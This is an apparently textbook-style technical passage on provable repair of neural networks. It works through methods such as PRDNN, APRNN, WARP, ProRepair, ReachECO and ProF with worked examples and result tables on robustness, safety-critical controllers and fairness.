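In the worked example, h₃ must stay off at x = 0.5, which requires 0.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0.5. PRDNN's answer violates this because it makes the left side 0.567. The smallest allowed change to the first layer alone is the one that totals 1.9. If the constant in the output may also change, lowering it by 0.3 and raising the weight into h₃ by 0.733 again gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. The total change is then 1.033, which is less than PRDNN's. Allowing later constants to change can therefore reduce the total by more than the extra requirements increase it.

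The weakness of this approach is that it fixes the neurons' states in advance. APRNN normally takes them from the original network. A repair may exist only for other states, so the layer may be repairable even when the linear program has no solution. In the case with three inputs on one line, APRNN also fails with the original states. It succeeds if the input 2.5 gets the states of 1.5, which puts a bend between 2.5 and the other two inputs.

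### Results with APRNN

Tao and colleagues repaired three handwritten-digit classifiers, using 100 foggy images for each. They measured generalization on 9,000 other foggy images and drawdown on 10,000 clear ones. They also reimplemented PRDNN for comparison. A "3 × 100" network has three layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer.

| Network | Method | Drawdown | Generalization | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
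| 3 × 100 | APRNN | 1.3 points | 31.5 points | 5 s |
| 3 × 100 | PRDNN | 2.1 | 23.3 | 187 s |
| 9 × 100 | APRNN | 2.7 | 19.1 | 92 s |
| 9 × 100 | PRDNN | 9.6 | 9.2 | 11 s |
| 9 × 200 | APRNN | 1.4 | 24.7 | 372 s |
| 9 × 200 | PRDNN | 3.9 | 6.6 | 15 s |

APRNN did better on both measures in all three networks but was much slower on the two deeper ones. The two programs edited different layers in two of the networks, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

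For comparison, a lookup table that stores the 100 pictures and their right answers took less than a second to set up, got the whole list right and caused no drawdown, but it did not help with any other foggy digit. REASSURE's local patches did not generalize here either. Correcting only a finite list is therefore easy. A weight repair is worthwhile only if it also corrects similar inputs, which a guarantee about individual points does not cover.

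APRNN can also handle much larger networks. Tao and colleagues used it to repair ResNet152, with 60 million parameters, and VGG19, with 144 million, on 50 misclassified photographs at a time. PRDNN ran out of memory on both networks, using a machine with 384 gigabytes. APRNN took between 32 and 61 minutes and lowered accuracy by at most 1.33 percentage points. When the 50 photographs were foggy, accuracy on the same photographs with lighter or heavier fog rose by 19 points in ResNet152 and 23 points in VGG19, though this is a mild test of generalization because it involved no new scenes.

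Smooth activation functions are a problem for APRNN because it can use only the straight parts of a function. Hardswish, for example, is straight only below −3 and above 3, so the repair has to push every neuron out of the curved middle for each listed input. After a repair on 100 foggy digits, a Hardswish network lost 25 percentage points of accuracy on clear digits, and a network with GELU, the activation function in many language models, lost 42 points.

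### Transformers and the last layer

Repairing only the last layer avoids the problem of activation functions. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, does this for transformers that classify images. The linear program is simpler, but it still becomes too large when there are 1,000 classes. For one of the paper's networks, solving it ran out of memory with more than 700 photographs in the repair set.

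Changing only the weights for classes that occur in the repair set makes the problem smaller. The correct class must then score higher than the other classes in the set, and higher than the highest score that the original network gave to any class. The scores of the remaining classes do not change, so the second condition keeps them all below the correct class. The 700 photographs came from 14 classes, so the number of constraints fell from 700,000 to 10,500 and the time from almost eight hours to under five minutes.

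After repair with sets of 2,000 to 10,000 photographs altered by fog, frost, snow or brightness, two vision transformers lost at most 0.05 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs and gained 31 to 45 points on unseen altered photographs of the same classes. Fine-tuning all layers of one of these networks on 2,000 photographs reduced its accuracy from 77.0% to 0.2%.

But the same linear program lowered the accuracy of ResNet152 by 11.3 points with 2,000 photographs. Editing the last layer thus works well for only some architectures, and Nawas and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for the difference.

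A sentiment classifier may have only two classes, which leaves few weights to adjust in the last layer. *WARP* therefore repairs the layer just before it in two language classifiers, BERT and DistilBERT. It keeps the ordinary architecture and doesn't fix the neurons' states, so the formula N(x) + JΔ is only approximate. Each round minimizes the sum of the squared weight changes, applies the result and recomputes the formula at the new weights. The repair stops only once the real network gets every listed input right by a set margin, which took four to six rounds. The guarantee comes from this final check, since solving the approximate problem doesn't guarantee that the real network is correct on those inputs.

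After each repair, the classifier was right on all the listed inputs, which were 47 to 108 sentences altered to mislead it. In the sentiment task, DistilBERT's accuracy on other altered sentences rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 91.4%. In the other task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the gains were under nine points and the losses were 13 to 15 points. These losses occurred even though the program also required predictions on 200 to 800 other inputs to stay the same. Without that requirement, general accuracy fell to almost zero, even though the program still searched for a small weight change.

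### Inputs next to the ones on the list

A point guarantee can hold at two inputs and fail at every input between them, because the network's function may bend there. Tao and colleagues show this with the small network from their three-input example. They require an output between 0 and 0.4 at x = 1.5 and x = 3, and set two other requirements for negative inputs. The repaired network gives 0.35 and 0.4, but one of its neurons switches on at x = 2, where the output peaks at 0.532. The original network gave 0.5 there, so the repair made the fault between the two listed inputs slightly worse.

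Listing more inputs shrinks the gaps between them but cannot eliminate them, and each new input adds constraints. PRDNN and APRNN both have versions that cover whole regions by ensuring that the network is linear between the points they check.

As a partial substitute, *WARP* calculates a radius around each repaired input within which the label provably stays the same. The radius is the margin divided by twice an upper bound on how fast the scores can change. In the sentiment task, the median radius was 0.211 for DistilBERT and 0.016 for BERT. These radii are very conservative, since in random tests the label first changed at 25 to 400 times the radius. However, the radius applies to the internal numbers that enter the edited layer, and changing a single word can move those numbers by more than the radius, so it does not show that any particular rewording of the sentence is safe.

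## Enforcing a safety property over a whole region of inputs

An ACAS Xu rule covers a box of infinitely many inputs, but for a ReLU network it can be enough to enforce the rule at a finite list of points, because the network is linear within each linear region. The output at any point in such a region is a weighted average of the outputs at its corners. If the rule is a set of linear inequalities on the scores and holds at every corner, it also holds for any weighted average of the corner scores, and therefore throughout the region.

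### Checking the corners

Sotoudeh and Thakur use this fact to turn region repair into point repair. PRDNN divides the region named in the property into its linear regions, lists the corners of each, and solves the same linear program as for any other list of inputs. The borders of the linear regions must not move during the repair, because then the program would have checked the wrong points. PRDNN's two-channel network keeps the borders fixed because its repairs leave the neurons' on/off states unchanged.

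The example reuses the small network from the point repair, N(x) = −ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), but its output must now lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The output is −0.5 at x = 0.5, falls to −1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so the network violates the property for every x above 0.8. The interval spans two linear regions that meet at x = 1, with corners at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The corner at 1 counts twice because the output of a repaired two-channel network can jump there. Δ₂ and Δ₃ are again the changes to the weights from x to the second and third neurons, and Δ₄ is the change to the third neuron's constant.

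| Corner | Output after the repair |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ |
| 1, from the left | −1 − Δ₂ |
| 1, from the right | −1 − Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ |
| 1.5 | −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ |

The paper leaves Δ₃ and Δ₄ out of the third formula, but this doesn't affect the answer.

The output at 0.5 must be at most −0.4, so Δ₂ must be at least −0.2. The output just left of 1 must be at least −0.8, so Δ₂ must also be at most −0.2, which makes it exactly −0.2. With Δ₃ and Δ₄ at zero, the other two outputs are −0.8 and −0.7, both within the range, so this single change repairs the whole interval. If the lower limit had been −0.79, the program would have had no solution, which would have proved that no change to this layer works.

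As in point repair, PRDNN finds the smallest change to the chosen layer or proves that there is none. But region repair requires piecewise-linear activation functions, so it does not work with tanh.

### Lines of fog and slices of airspace

In the foggy-digit experiment, each region was a straight line from a clear picture to its foggy version. A hundred lines produced 16,024 corners, or about 160 per line. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the second and third layers of the three-layer network separately. They did not repair the first layer, which has a weight from each of the 784 pixels to every neuron and would have made the linear program very large.

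| Lines | Method | Accuracy gained on unseen foggy digits | Accuracy lost on clear digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | PRDNN, second layer | 30.7 points | 1.3 points | 115 s |
| 10 | PRDNN, third layer | 32.1 | 5.7 | 1.7 s |
| 10 | Fine-tuning, lower rate | 27.5 | 8.3 | 0.6 s |
| 10 | Fine-tuning, higher rate | 4.2 | 56.0 | 0.4 s |
| 100 | PRDNN, second layer | 42.9 | 2.4 | 656 s |
| 100 | PRDNN, third layer | 46.0 | 5.9 | 18 s |
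| 100 | Fine-tuning, lower rate | 60.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 s |
| 100 | Fine-tuning, higher rate | 37.7 | 31.4 | 3.1 s |

With 10 lines, PRDNN generalized better than fine-tuning and caused less drawdown. With 100 lines, the better fine-tuning setting generalized much better than PRDNN, and only PRDNN's second-layer repair caused less drawdown than fine-tuning. A minimal repair changes the network no more than the listed regions require, which helps when examples are scarce, but fine-tuning benefits more from additional examples.

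The aircraft experiment concerned the "weak left" rule, whose box has five dimensions. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical results suggesting that the number of linear regions grows roughly like mⁿ for a network with m neurons and a box with n dimensions. For 300 neurons, that is 90,000 in two dimensions and 2.4 trillion in five. Programs that compute the linear regions could handle only two dimensions in networks of this size, so Sotoudeh and Thakur chose ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations. These slices had more than 150,000 corners. Changing the last layer worked, and PRDNN proved that changing any other single layer of the two-channel network could not.

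The proof covers only these ten slices of the five-dimensional box. The similar faulty inputs in the earlier comparison with fine-tuning came from 12 other slices. The repair corrected 94.69% of those inputs, so the network still breaks the rule elsewhere in the box.

A cautious form of fine-tuning, which changed one layer at a time and stopped early, did better on the unseen inputs. When applied to either of the last two layers, it corrected every unseen counterexample and broke fewer than 1% of the correct inputs, in under three seconds. But it got between 10 and 50 of the sampled repair points wrong, depending on the layer, while the original network had got only three wrong. PRDNN is necessary if the rule must hold on particular slices, but may not be if the goal is only to reduce violations overall.

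### Why there are too many corners

APRNN, the method of Tao and colleagues, requires each neuron to have the same state, on or off, at all corners of the chosen region. A neuron that is on at every corner is also on everywhere between them, so the repair turns the whole region into a single linear region, and enforcing the property at the corners enforces it throughout. APRNN therefore does not need to compute linear regions.

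A region repair would fix the earlier example, in which a point repair was right at x = 1.5 and x = 3, but the output exceeded its limit of 0.4 in between because a neuron switched on at x = 2. The region repair has to keep that neuron either on or off over the whole interval. For instance, lowering the neuron's constant from −2 to −3 keeps it off until x = 3. If the weight that makes the output rise is also lowered, from 0.366 to 0.2, the output rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.4 over the interval.

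A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, so five dimensions give 32 corners and 16 give 65,536. If all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit may vary, the box has about 10²³⁶ corners. Ma and colleagues (2025) measured how this growth affects APRNN. Repairing one 16-dimensional region required a linear program with more than a billion coefficients, which took over 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory. Of 20 such repairs on a digit classifier, 18 succeeded, but one of those lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. On a classifier of everyday objects, none of the 20 repairs in ten dimensions succeeded.

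The ACAS Xu boxes have only 32 corners, but they are so large that forcing every neuron to stay on or off throughout one of them is impractical. APRNN therefore needs someone to divide the box into more than 500 parts before the repair starts.

### Bounds instead of corners

A verifier can avoid corners by calculating limits for each neuron's value. The simplest limits are interval bounds, which it calculates by passing the lowest and highest possible values from layer to layer. In the small network above, when x is between 0.5 and 1.5, ReLU(x) lies between 0.5 and 1.5, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 0.5, and ReLU(−x) is zero. The output is the second value minus the first, so interval bounds place it between −1.5 and 0, while its true range is −1 to −0.5. As in the earlier example of an incomplete verifier, the bounds are too wide because they don't account for both neurons depending on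 the same x.

Linear relaxation keeps track of this dependence. Suppose a neuron receives a value z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, so that the neuron may be on or off. The verifier replaces its curve with two straight lines, one below it and one above:

kz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with k between 0 and 1.

The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU curve. The lower one passes through zero, and the verifier can choose its slope k. In the example, z = x − 1 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the upper line is 0.5x − 0.25. With k = 1 the lower line is x − 1. Subtracting x from both gives

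−1 ≤ N(x) ≤ −0.5x − 0.25.

The right side is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals −0.5, so both limits are exact. With k = 0, the lower limit would have been −1.5, no better than the interval bound.

These lines also remove the need to check every corner. A linear function over a box is lowest at the corner where each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit. For 784 pixels, finding that corner means checking the signs of 784 coefficients instead of checking 10²³⁶ corners.

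In deeper networks the linear bounds are usually loose, and the looseness adds up from layer to layer. Dividing the input box into smaller boxes tightens the bounds, because fewer neurons can switch between on and off within each box. If the interval in the example is split at x = 1, each neuron stays either on or off throughout each half, so the linear bounds are exact whatever the slope.

### Repairing, checking and splitting

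*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) combines such bounds with repair. If the verifier cannot prove the property for a box, the method splits the box in half and treats each half separately. When it cannot split further, it takes a counterexample, finds the neuron whose value most affects the violation, adjusts that value and runs the verifier again. Each repaired box gets its own version of the network, and gates send each input to the right version.

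Separate versions cannot conflict, but the user ends up with a collection of networks. Dong and colleagues also set no limit on the size of the changes, since they consider the property more important than keeping the changes small. Over 587 repair tasks, their success rates were 98% for ACAS Xu, 95% for handwritten digits and 97% for everyday objects. The repaired networks agreed with the originals on 97.5% of inputs on average.

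ProRepair, the method of Ma and colleagues (2025), produces a single repaired network. It divides the network into a feature extractor, the earlier layers, which turn an input into features, and a classifier head, the last layers, which turn features into scores. PRDNN and APRNN work best on late layers, but changes there move the borders between classes for all inputs. ProRepair leaves the head alone and changes the feature extractor, in these steps:

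1. It calculates linear bounds for the whole network over the input box. If they prove the property, the work is done.
2. Otherwise it takes the input where the bounds look worst and runs the network on it. If the output breaks the rule, this input is a counterexample.
3. It looks for a small box of features that the head already classifies correctly, near the counterexample's own features.
4. It adjusts the feature extractor until the counterexample's features lie in that box.
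5. It calculates the bounds again, splits every input box that still fails, and repeats the process.

A two-dimensional example illustrates the third step. Suppose the head is correct whenever the first feature is at least as large as the second, and the counterexample's features are (1, 3). ProRepair starts with a box that extends 0.5 in each direction from this point. In the worst corner the first feature is 0.5 and the second is 3.5, so the box fails. ProRepair then moves the centre to the best corner, (1.5, 2.5), and checks again. After two more moves the centre is (2.5, 1.5). The first feature is now at least 2 and the second at most 2, so the head is correct everywhere in the box. For a real head with several layers, ProRepair uses linear relaxation to compute the bounds for each box.

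The fourth step uses ordinary gradient training to move the counterexample's features towards the centre of the box. In the example, once they are within 0.5 of the centre, they must lie inside the box and the answer is right. Aiming for the centre seems to require a larger change than aiming for the nearest edge, but it prevents training from stalling just outside the box, which can happen with an edge target because the gradient fades as the features approach it.

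Splitting every dimension at once would again produce 2ᵈ boxes, so ProRepair splits one at a time. It multiplies the width of each dimension by the size of its coefficients in the unproved bounds and splits the dimension with the highest product. A dimension of width 1 with a coefficient of 3 is therefore split before one of width 4 with a coefficient of 0.5. On 36 ACAS Xu networks, choosing by width alone repaired 34 and took 358 steps on average, while ProRepair's rule repaired all 36 in an average of 150 steps.

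ProRepair returns a network only when its bounds prove the property for every part, so any network it returns is guaranteed to have the property. But ProRepair doesn't minimize any weight norm. Its training step measures distance between features and doesn't limit how much the extractor's weights change. A failure is also less informative than with PRDNN, because a repair may still exist when ProRepair reaches its limit of 10,000 parts.

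### How well ProRepair works on regions

Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair on the 36 ACAS Xu networks and the rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst advisory. ProRepair repaired all 36, taking 0.9 to 21 seconds each, while APRNN repaired eight. Linear bounds alone were too loose for some of the hardest parts of the input region, so ProRepair also called a complete verifier each time the number of parts doubled. It ended with 22 to 445 parts, fewer than the 500 or more that APRNN needs at the start.

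This is a proof for the full five-dimensional box, which PRDNN did not attempt. But there was an acceptable reason for the networks' violations of this rule, so the result shows that ProRepair can enforce a difficult rule and gives no reason to think that the aircraft would be safer. The ACAS Xu training and test data are not public, and Ma and colleagues report the number of parts for these repairs instead of accuracy, so it is unclear how much the networks' other advice changed. Sun and colleagues' search had removed all sampled violations of the same rule in one network, but without a proof that none remained.

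The other region tests concerned pictures. The repaired network had to give the right label to a picture even if some of its pixels changed slightly, and the number of these pixels is the dimension of the region. With up to 16 dimensions on handwritten digits and up to 10 on traffic signs and everyday objects, ProRepair succeeded every time and needed at most about three seconds. It then repaired the object classifier for larger numbers of pixels:

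| Dimensions | Successful repairs, of 50 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1.3 s |
| 60 | 49 | 1.3 s |
| 100 | 48 | 1.5 s |
| 140 | 41 | 0.9 s |
| 160 | 41 | 2.1 s |

Accuracy after these repairs was about 76.3% at every size. The failures occurred because the verifier's bounds became too loose, and using stronger verifiers reduced the number of failures.

In a further test, all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit could vary at once, but each by only 0.001, and 49 of 50 repairs succeeded. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, neighbouring values in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so the region would contain no 8-bit image other than the original.

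The difference between the methods widened when several images were repaired together. With 20 images of everyday objects, APRNN succeeded in all 20 trials with up to five dimensions and in none with six or more. ProRepair succeeded in every trial up to ten dimensions, the most tested. Each added image adds constraints for its corners and fixed states to APRNN's linear program, which changes only a few layers, whereas ProRepair can adjust the whole feature extractor.

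### When does the loop stop?

ProRepair and the loop of repair and verification that Goldberger and colleagues used on ACAS Xu are both forms of counterexample-guided repair. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* describes this kind of repair as an optimization problem with infinitely many constraints. The goal is to minimize an objective J(θ) over the weights θ while the property holds for every input x in the region. Each round solves an easier problem in which the property has to hold only for the counterexamples found so far.

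Whether the rounds ever end depends on the model and on which counterexamples the verifier returns. Boetius and colleagues prove the following:

| Model | Counterexample returned | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model or a single ReLU neuron | The worst one | Yes, under mild assumptions |
| Neural network, bounded inputs | The worst one | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded inputs | The worst one | No |
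| Any of these | Any one | No |

In the earlier one-neuron model, whose output θ − x must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1, the choice of counterexample determines whether the repair finishes. Suppose θ starts at 0. A verifier that looks for the worst violation returns x = 1, the smallest correction raises θ to 1, and the repair is complete after one round. Another verifier might return the midpoint of the inputs that still fail. It would return 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875 and so on, and θ would approach 1 without reaching it.

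A safety margin ends this particular sequence. If every correction must make the output at least 0.01 at the counterexample, θ passes 1 in the sixth round, and the repair is slightly larger than necessary.

Finding the worst counterexample takes longer than finding just any counterexample, and repair usually finishes sooner with the quicker verifier. On ACAS Xu, using the worst counterexamples took fewer rounds in 79% of cases, but stopping at the first one took less time in 97%. The repair loop stopped in all of Boetius and colleagues' experiments, though no theorem guarantees that it will. ProRepair ensures that it stops by limiting the number of training steps and parts, so it may return no repair.

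### Controllers that act repeatedly

A network that controls a vehicle chooses actions repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. A crash can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a car that travels at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, no later action can prevent a crash. The repair has to change an earlier action, and the property has to cover whole trajectories. Two papers from November 2026 address this problem.

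*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method for repairing controllers that divide the possible states into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. ReachECO changes the action in selected cells by adding a small circuit rather than changing weights. It starts with boxes that cover all starting states and calculates boxes guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach by the next step. If a box leads to an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a different action there. If no action helps, it goes back one step and looks for an action that allows two safe steps, then three, and so on. Different failures may call for different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for a choice of one action per cell that fixes all the failures. ReachECO then repeats the check. If the boxes for one step all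 lie within those for the step before, the system can reach no new states and stays safe indefinitely.

ReachECO always stops if the solver finds a consistent choice whenever one exists, because the numbers of cells and actions are finite. It returns either a controller with a proof or "unknown".

In the first test, a car had to follow another without hitting it. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for an unlimited time. Given only the definition of a collision, it took 19 seconds on average and changed 12.6% of the cells. When it was also given the states from which a collision is unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8.2%. With the same extra information, a loop of verification and fine-tuning took 25 seconds and changed 96.9%. Retraining without that information took 47 seconds, and every resulting controller caused collisions in simulation.

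The second test was a docking manoeuvre that took more than 850 steps to check. ReachECO proved all three controllers safe in 15 to 65 minutes. The worst had failed in 24% of simulated runs, and correcting it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Another controller needed no change.

In the third test, a car had to steer around two obstacles. Its controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the check found a possible accident after three steps, and ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds. The simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells. These cells may contain rare faults that sampling missed, or the calculated boxes may have been too large and the controller already safe. All three systems have few dimensions, and Kresse and colleagues say that handling larger systems is the most important remaining challenge.

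Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, consider a controller with a proof of safety that a new obstacle makes invalid. The proof is a barrier certificate, a function B that is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. It also has to satisfy

B(next state) ≤ λB(current state), with λ between 0 and 1,

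at every safe state. If B is zero or negative now, it will be zero or negative after the next step too, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

Here B is a neural network, and the method first tries to repair B instead of the controller. Within a box around the new obstacle, it uses a linear program to search for new weights for B's last layer. If there are none, the method adjusts the controller with gradient steps and solves the linear program again after each one. If that also fails, it retrains both networks from scratch for that box. Outside the box, the old controller and certificate stay in use, and the method finally checks that the old and new parts fit together at the border.

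The linear program checks a grid of points with a safety margin. If the function changes by at most L per unit of distance and every point in the input region is within η of a grid point, a margin of Lη at the grid points guarantees the property at every point in between. This method doesn't require linear regions, but the number of grid points also grows quickly with dimension. With 100 points per dimension, the grid has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 10 billion in five.

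The method restored the proof for all five new obstacles in each of four simple control tasks. Complete retraining succeeded within two hours in only three cases, each involving the first obstacle in a task. Lv and colleagues report that their method was 17.3 times faster on average in those three cases, with speed-ups of about 22, 26 and 3.5. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the originals.

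## Repairing unfair predictions

A fairness repair requires similar people to get the same prediction, but it doesn't specify which one. A lender may accept both of two similar applicants or reject both, whereas a stop sign must get the label "stop sign". Each person in the repair set therefore adds an "or" to the conditions, which a linear program cannot express.

Ma and colleagues presented ProF in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* at a conference in November 2025. Like ProRepair, ProF divides the network into a feature extractor and a classifier head, which in ProF is just the last layer. It first trains the extractor to give similar people similar features. It then computes the smallest change to the last layer such that, for every person x in the repair set, everyone in S(x), the set of people similar to x, gets the same decision.

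### Similar features for similar people

For each S(x), ProF calculates interval bounds on every feature and adds up the widths of the intervals. The features of two people in the set cannot differ by more than this total, if one measures the difference as the sum of absolute differences. Gradient training then minimizes

average of (current total width / original total width) + prediction error.

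The average covers the repair set, and the prediction error is measured on a small sample of the training data, usually 500 people. If the first term reached zero, everyone in the same S(x) would have identical features. The second term is necessary because an extractor could also bring the first term to zero by giving identical features to all applicants, including dissimilar ones.

The intervals cover every pair of similar people, not only sampled pairs. However, ProF stops after 200 training steps, when the intervals may still be much wider than zero, so this stage alone does not prove that the network is fair.

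### The smallest change to the last layer

The second stage can be worked out by hand for the network used earlier to illustrate incomplete verifiers. Its output is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂). The protected attribute x₁ lies between 0 and 8, and x₂ lies between −1 and 1. An output of zero or more is a favourable decision. The true outputs over these ranges go down to −0.6, so some people get a favourable decision and others do not.

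Making every decision unfavourable would mean lowering the constant by more than 1, because h₁ and h₂ can both be zero. It takes a smaller change to make every decision favourable by moving the two weights towards zero. If both weights become −a, the output is 1 − a(h₁ + h₂), so a can be at most 1 divided by the largest possible value of h₁ + h₂. That value depends on how precisely one describes the features:

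| Description of the features | Largest h₁ + h₂ | New weights | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 28 | −0.0357 | 0.129 |
| Symbolic bounds | 19.6 | −0.0510 | 0.098 |
| Exact set | 16 | −0.0625 | 0.075 |

The box allows both neurons to reach 14 at the same time. The symbolic bounds keep track of the inputs, with h₁ ≤ 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2 and h₂ ≤ 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2. Adding them cancels x₂ and leaves 1.4x₁ + 8.4, which is at most 19.6. The actual sum is largest at a corner such as x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 1, where h₁ is 14 and h₂ is 2. Changing the two weights by different amounts does not give a smaller total in any of the three cases.

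All three repairs make the decisions the same throughout the set, but the repair based on the box is 71% larger than necessary and the one based on symbolic bounds is 31% larger. Looser bounds require a larger edit because the edit must also correct combinations of features that no input produces. ProF uses the symbolic bounds. When Ma and colleagues used boxes on real networks instead, the last layer changed more and accuracy was lower.

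Symbolic bounds make the calculation harder because the unknown weights multiply features that are also unknown. ProF removes the features by combining inequalities. In the example, multiplying the limits on h₁ and h₂ by a, multiplying x₁ ≤ 8 by 1.4a, and adding the results gives a(h₁ + h₂) ≤ 19.6a. The upper bound, 19.6a, contains no features. In general, the multipliers are extra unknowns that the solver finds together with the weights. They enter the conditions linearly, and by the duality theorem of linear programming, the best multipliers give exactly the worst case that the bounds allow.

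For the "or", ProF adds a variable Z for each person in the repair set, which must be 0 or 1. With L and U as the lower and upper limits on the output over S(x), and M as a very large number, it requires

L ≥ −M(1 − Z) and U < MZ.

If Z is 1, L must be at least zero, so everyone in the set gets a favourable decision, and the second condition has no effect. If Z is 0, everyone gets an unfavourable decision. Because variables like Z must be whole numbers, the problem is a mixed-integer linear program. The time needed to solve it can grow exponentially with the number of these variables, but that number depends only on the size of the repair set, not on the size of the network.

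The program always has a solution, since setting every last-layer weight to zero gives everyone the same score. It does not require x to keep the original decision or get the correct one. If rejecting everyone in S(x) takes a smaller weight change than accepting them, the repaired network rejects them, even if x was rightly accepted before.

The repair is also guaranteed to be smallest only in the last layer, after the extractor has changed. Suppose the first stage halves the four weights from x₁ and x₂ to the hidden neurons. The symbolic limit on h₁ + h₂ then falls to 9.8 and the output is at least 0.02, so the last layer needs no change. But the four weights, originally 1, 6, 1 and −6, have changed by a total of 7, far more than the 0.098 needed if only the last layer had changed.

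### Results and a second test of CARE

Ma and colleagues ran nine tests on networks that predict income, creditworthiness, whether a bank customer will accept an offer, and whether a defendant will reoffend (the Compas data). Each test concerned one protected attribute: gender, race or age. They compared ProF with three other methods. "Flipping" is fine-tuning on copies of the training data in which the protected attribute has a different value. GRFT trains the network to give similar outputs to pairs that it treated differently. The third was CARE, the swarm search of Sun and colleagues. These are the averages:

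| | Original | Flipping | CARE | GRFT | ProF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair cases among the 100 repair inputs | 9.22% | 3.56% | 3.33% | 2.78% | 0% |
| Unfair cases in the full data | 10.56% | 4.13% | 4.54% | 3.02% | 0.43% |
| Unfair cases among 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 1.90% | 3.49% | 1.31% | 0.33% |
| Accuracy lost, in points | – | 1.81 | 2.37 | 3.32 | 2.27 |
| Time | – | about 1 s | 244 s | about 1 s | 18 s |

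An unfair case is a person x for whom someone in S(x) gets a different decision. The figure of 10.56% is probably a mistake, because the nine results average 10.06%, but the difference hardly affects the comparison. Only the results in the first row are proven. The other two rows show how well the repair generalizes, and ProF's advantage there is large. Most of the original unfairness came from two of the tests on age, where ProF reduced the share of unfair cases from 44.86% to 0.49% in the Compas data and from 21.64% to 0.83% in the income data.

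The repair set explains part of this success. It consisted of 100 people picked at random from the training data, and the original networks treated only about nine of them unfairly. For the other 91 or so, decisions were already uniform and the program had to keep them that way, which limits side effects. The set also resembles the data used to measure generalization.

CARE does much worse here than in its own paper. Fine-tuning on flipped data, the simplest method in the comparison, left slightly fewer unfair cases in the full data than CARE did, lost less accuracy and took about a second. In three of the nine tests, CARE left more unfair cases in the full data than there had been before the repair. For example, the share of unfair cases for gender in the Compas data rose from 1.80% to 3.19%. For age in the same data, accuracy fell by 8.4 points. Sun and colleagues had tuned CARE separately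 for each task, so a different setting might have improved these results.

ProF may have removed unfairness from the credit networks by making them approve every applicant. In both credit tests, the repaired network was 69.67% accurate and had no unfair cases, either in the data or among the random inputs. About 70% of the applicants are good risks, so a network that approved everyone would have produced much the same figures. This is only an inference from the accuracy. It does not apply to the repaired income networks, which were 82% to 84% accurate, well above the 76% that a constant answer would achieve.

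ProF can also protect several attributes at once or use the relaxed definition of similarity. When it protected two attributes, the share of unfair cases in the full data fell from 26.26% to 1.85%. In six tests of the relaxed definition, similar people could also differ slightly in one other attribute, such as by one hour of work per week. The share fell from 6.68% to 0.52% with ProF, but only to 4.53% with flipping, which doesn't train the network on such differences. Predictions for all repair inputs were again fair, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.90 points over these harder tests.

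### Searching for the remaining unfair cases

Random samples can miss unfair cases that a deliberate search would find. Ma and colleagues therefore ran four bias-finding tools, ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair and the search part of GRFT, on each network before and after repair. Several of these tools follow gradients towards the decision boundary, where a change in the protected attribute is most likely to change the decision. The table shows the number of unfair cases found after the repair divided by the number found before, averaged over 16 combinations of dataset and protected attributes:

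| Tool | Flipping | CARE | GRFT | ProF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADF | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| EIDIG | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| NeuronFair | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| GRFT's search | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

Some repairs increased the number of unfair cases, which the averages don't show. Of the 64 individual results for each method, the number rose in 14 for CARE, 11 for flipping and seven for GRFT. The largest increase was for flipping on the credit network for gender, where NeuronFair found almost six times as many unfair cases as before the repair. None of ProF's results show an increase, though for race in the income data one tool still found 74% of the original number.

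After GRFT repaired the credit network for gender, the unfair share of random inputs fell from 7.43% to 1.98%, but ADF found 20% more unfair cases than before. Random sampling alone would have shown only the improvement. The repair had apparently reduced unfairness in most places but left plenty near the new boundary. However, a low count from gradient-based tools like ADF is weaker evidence than a high one, because a repair can also make the gradients less useful to the search.

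### Regions where the score changes quickly

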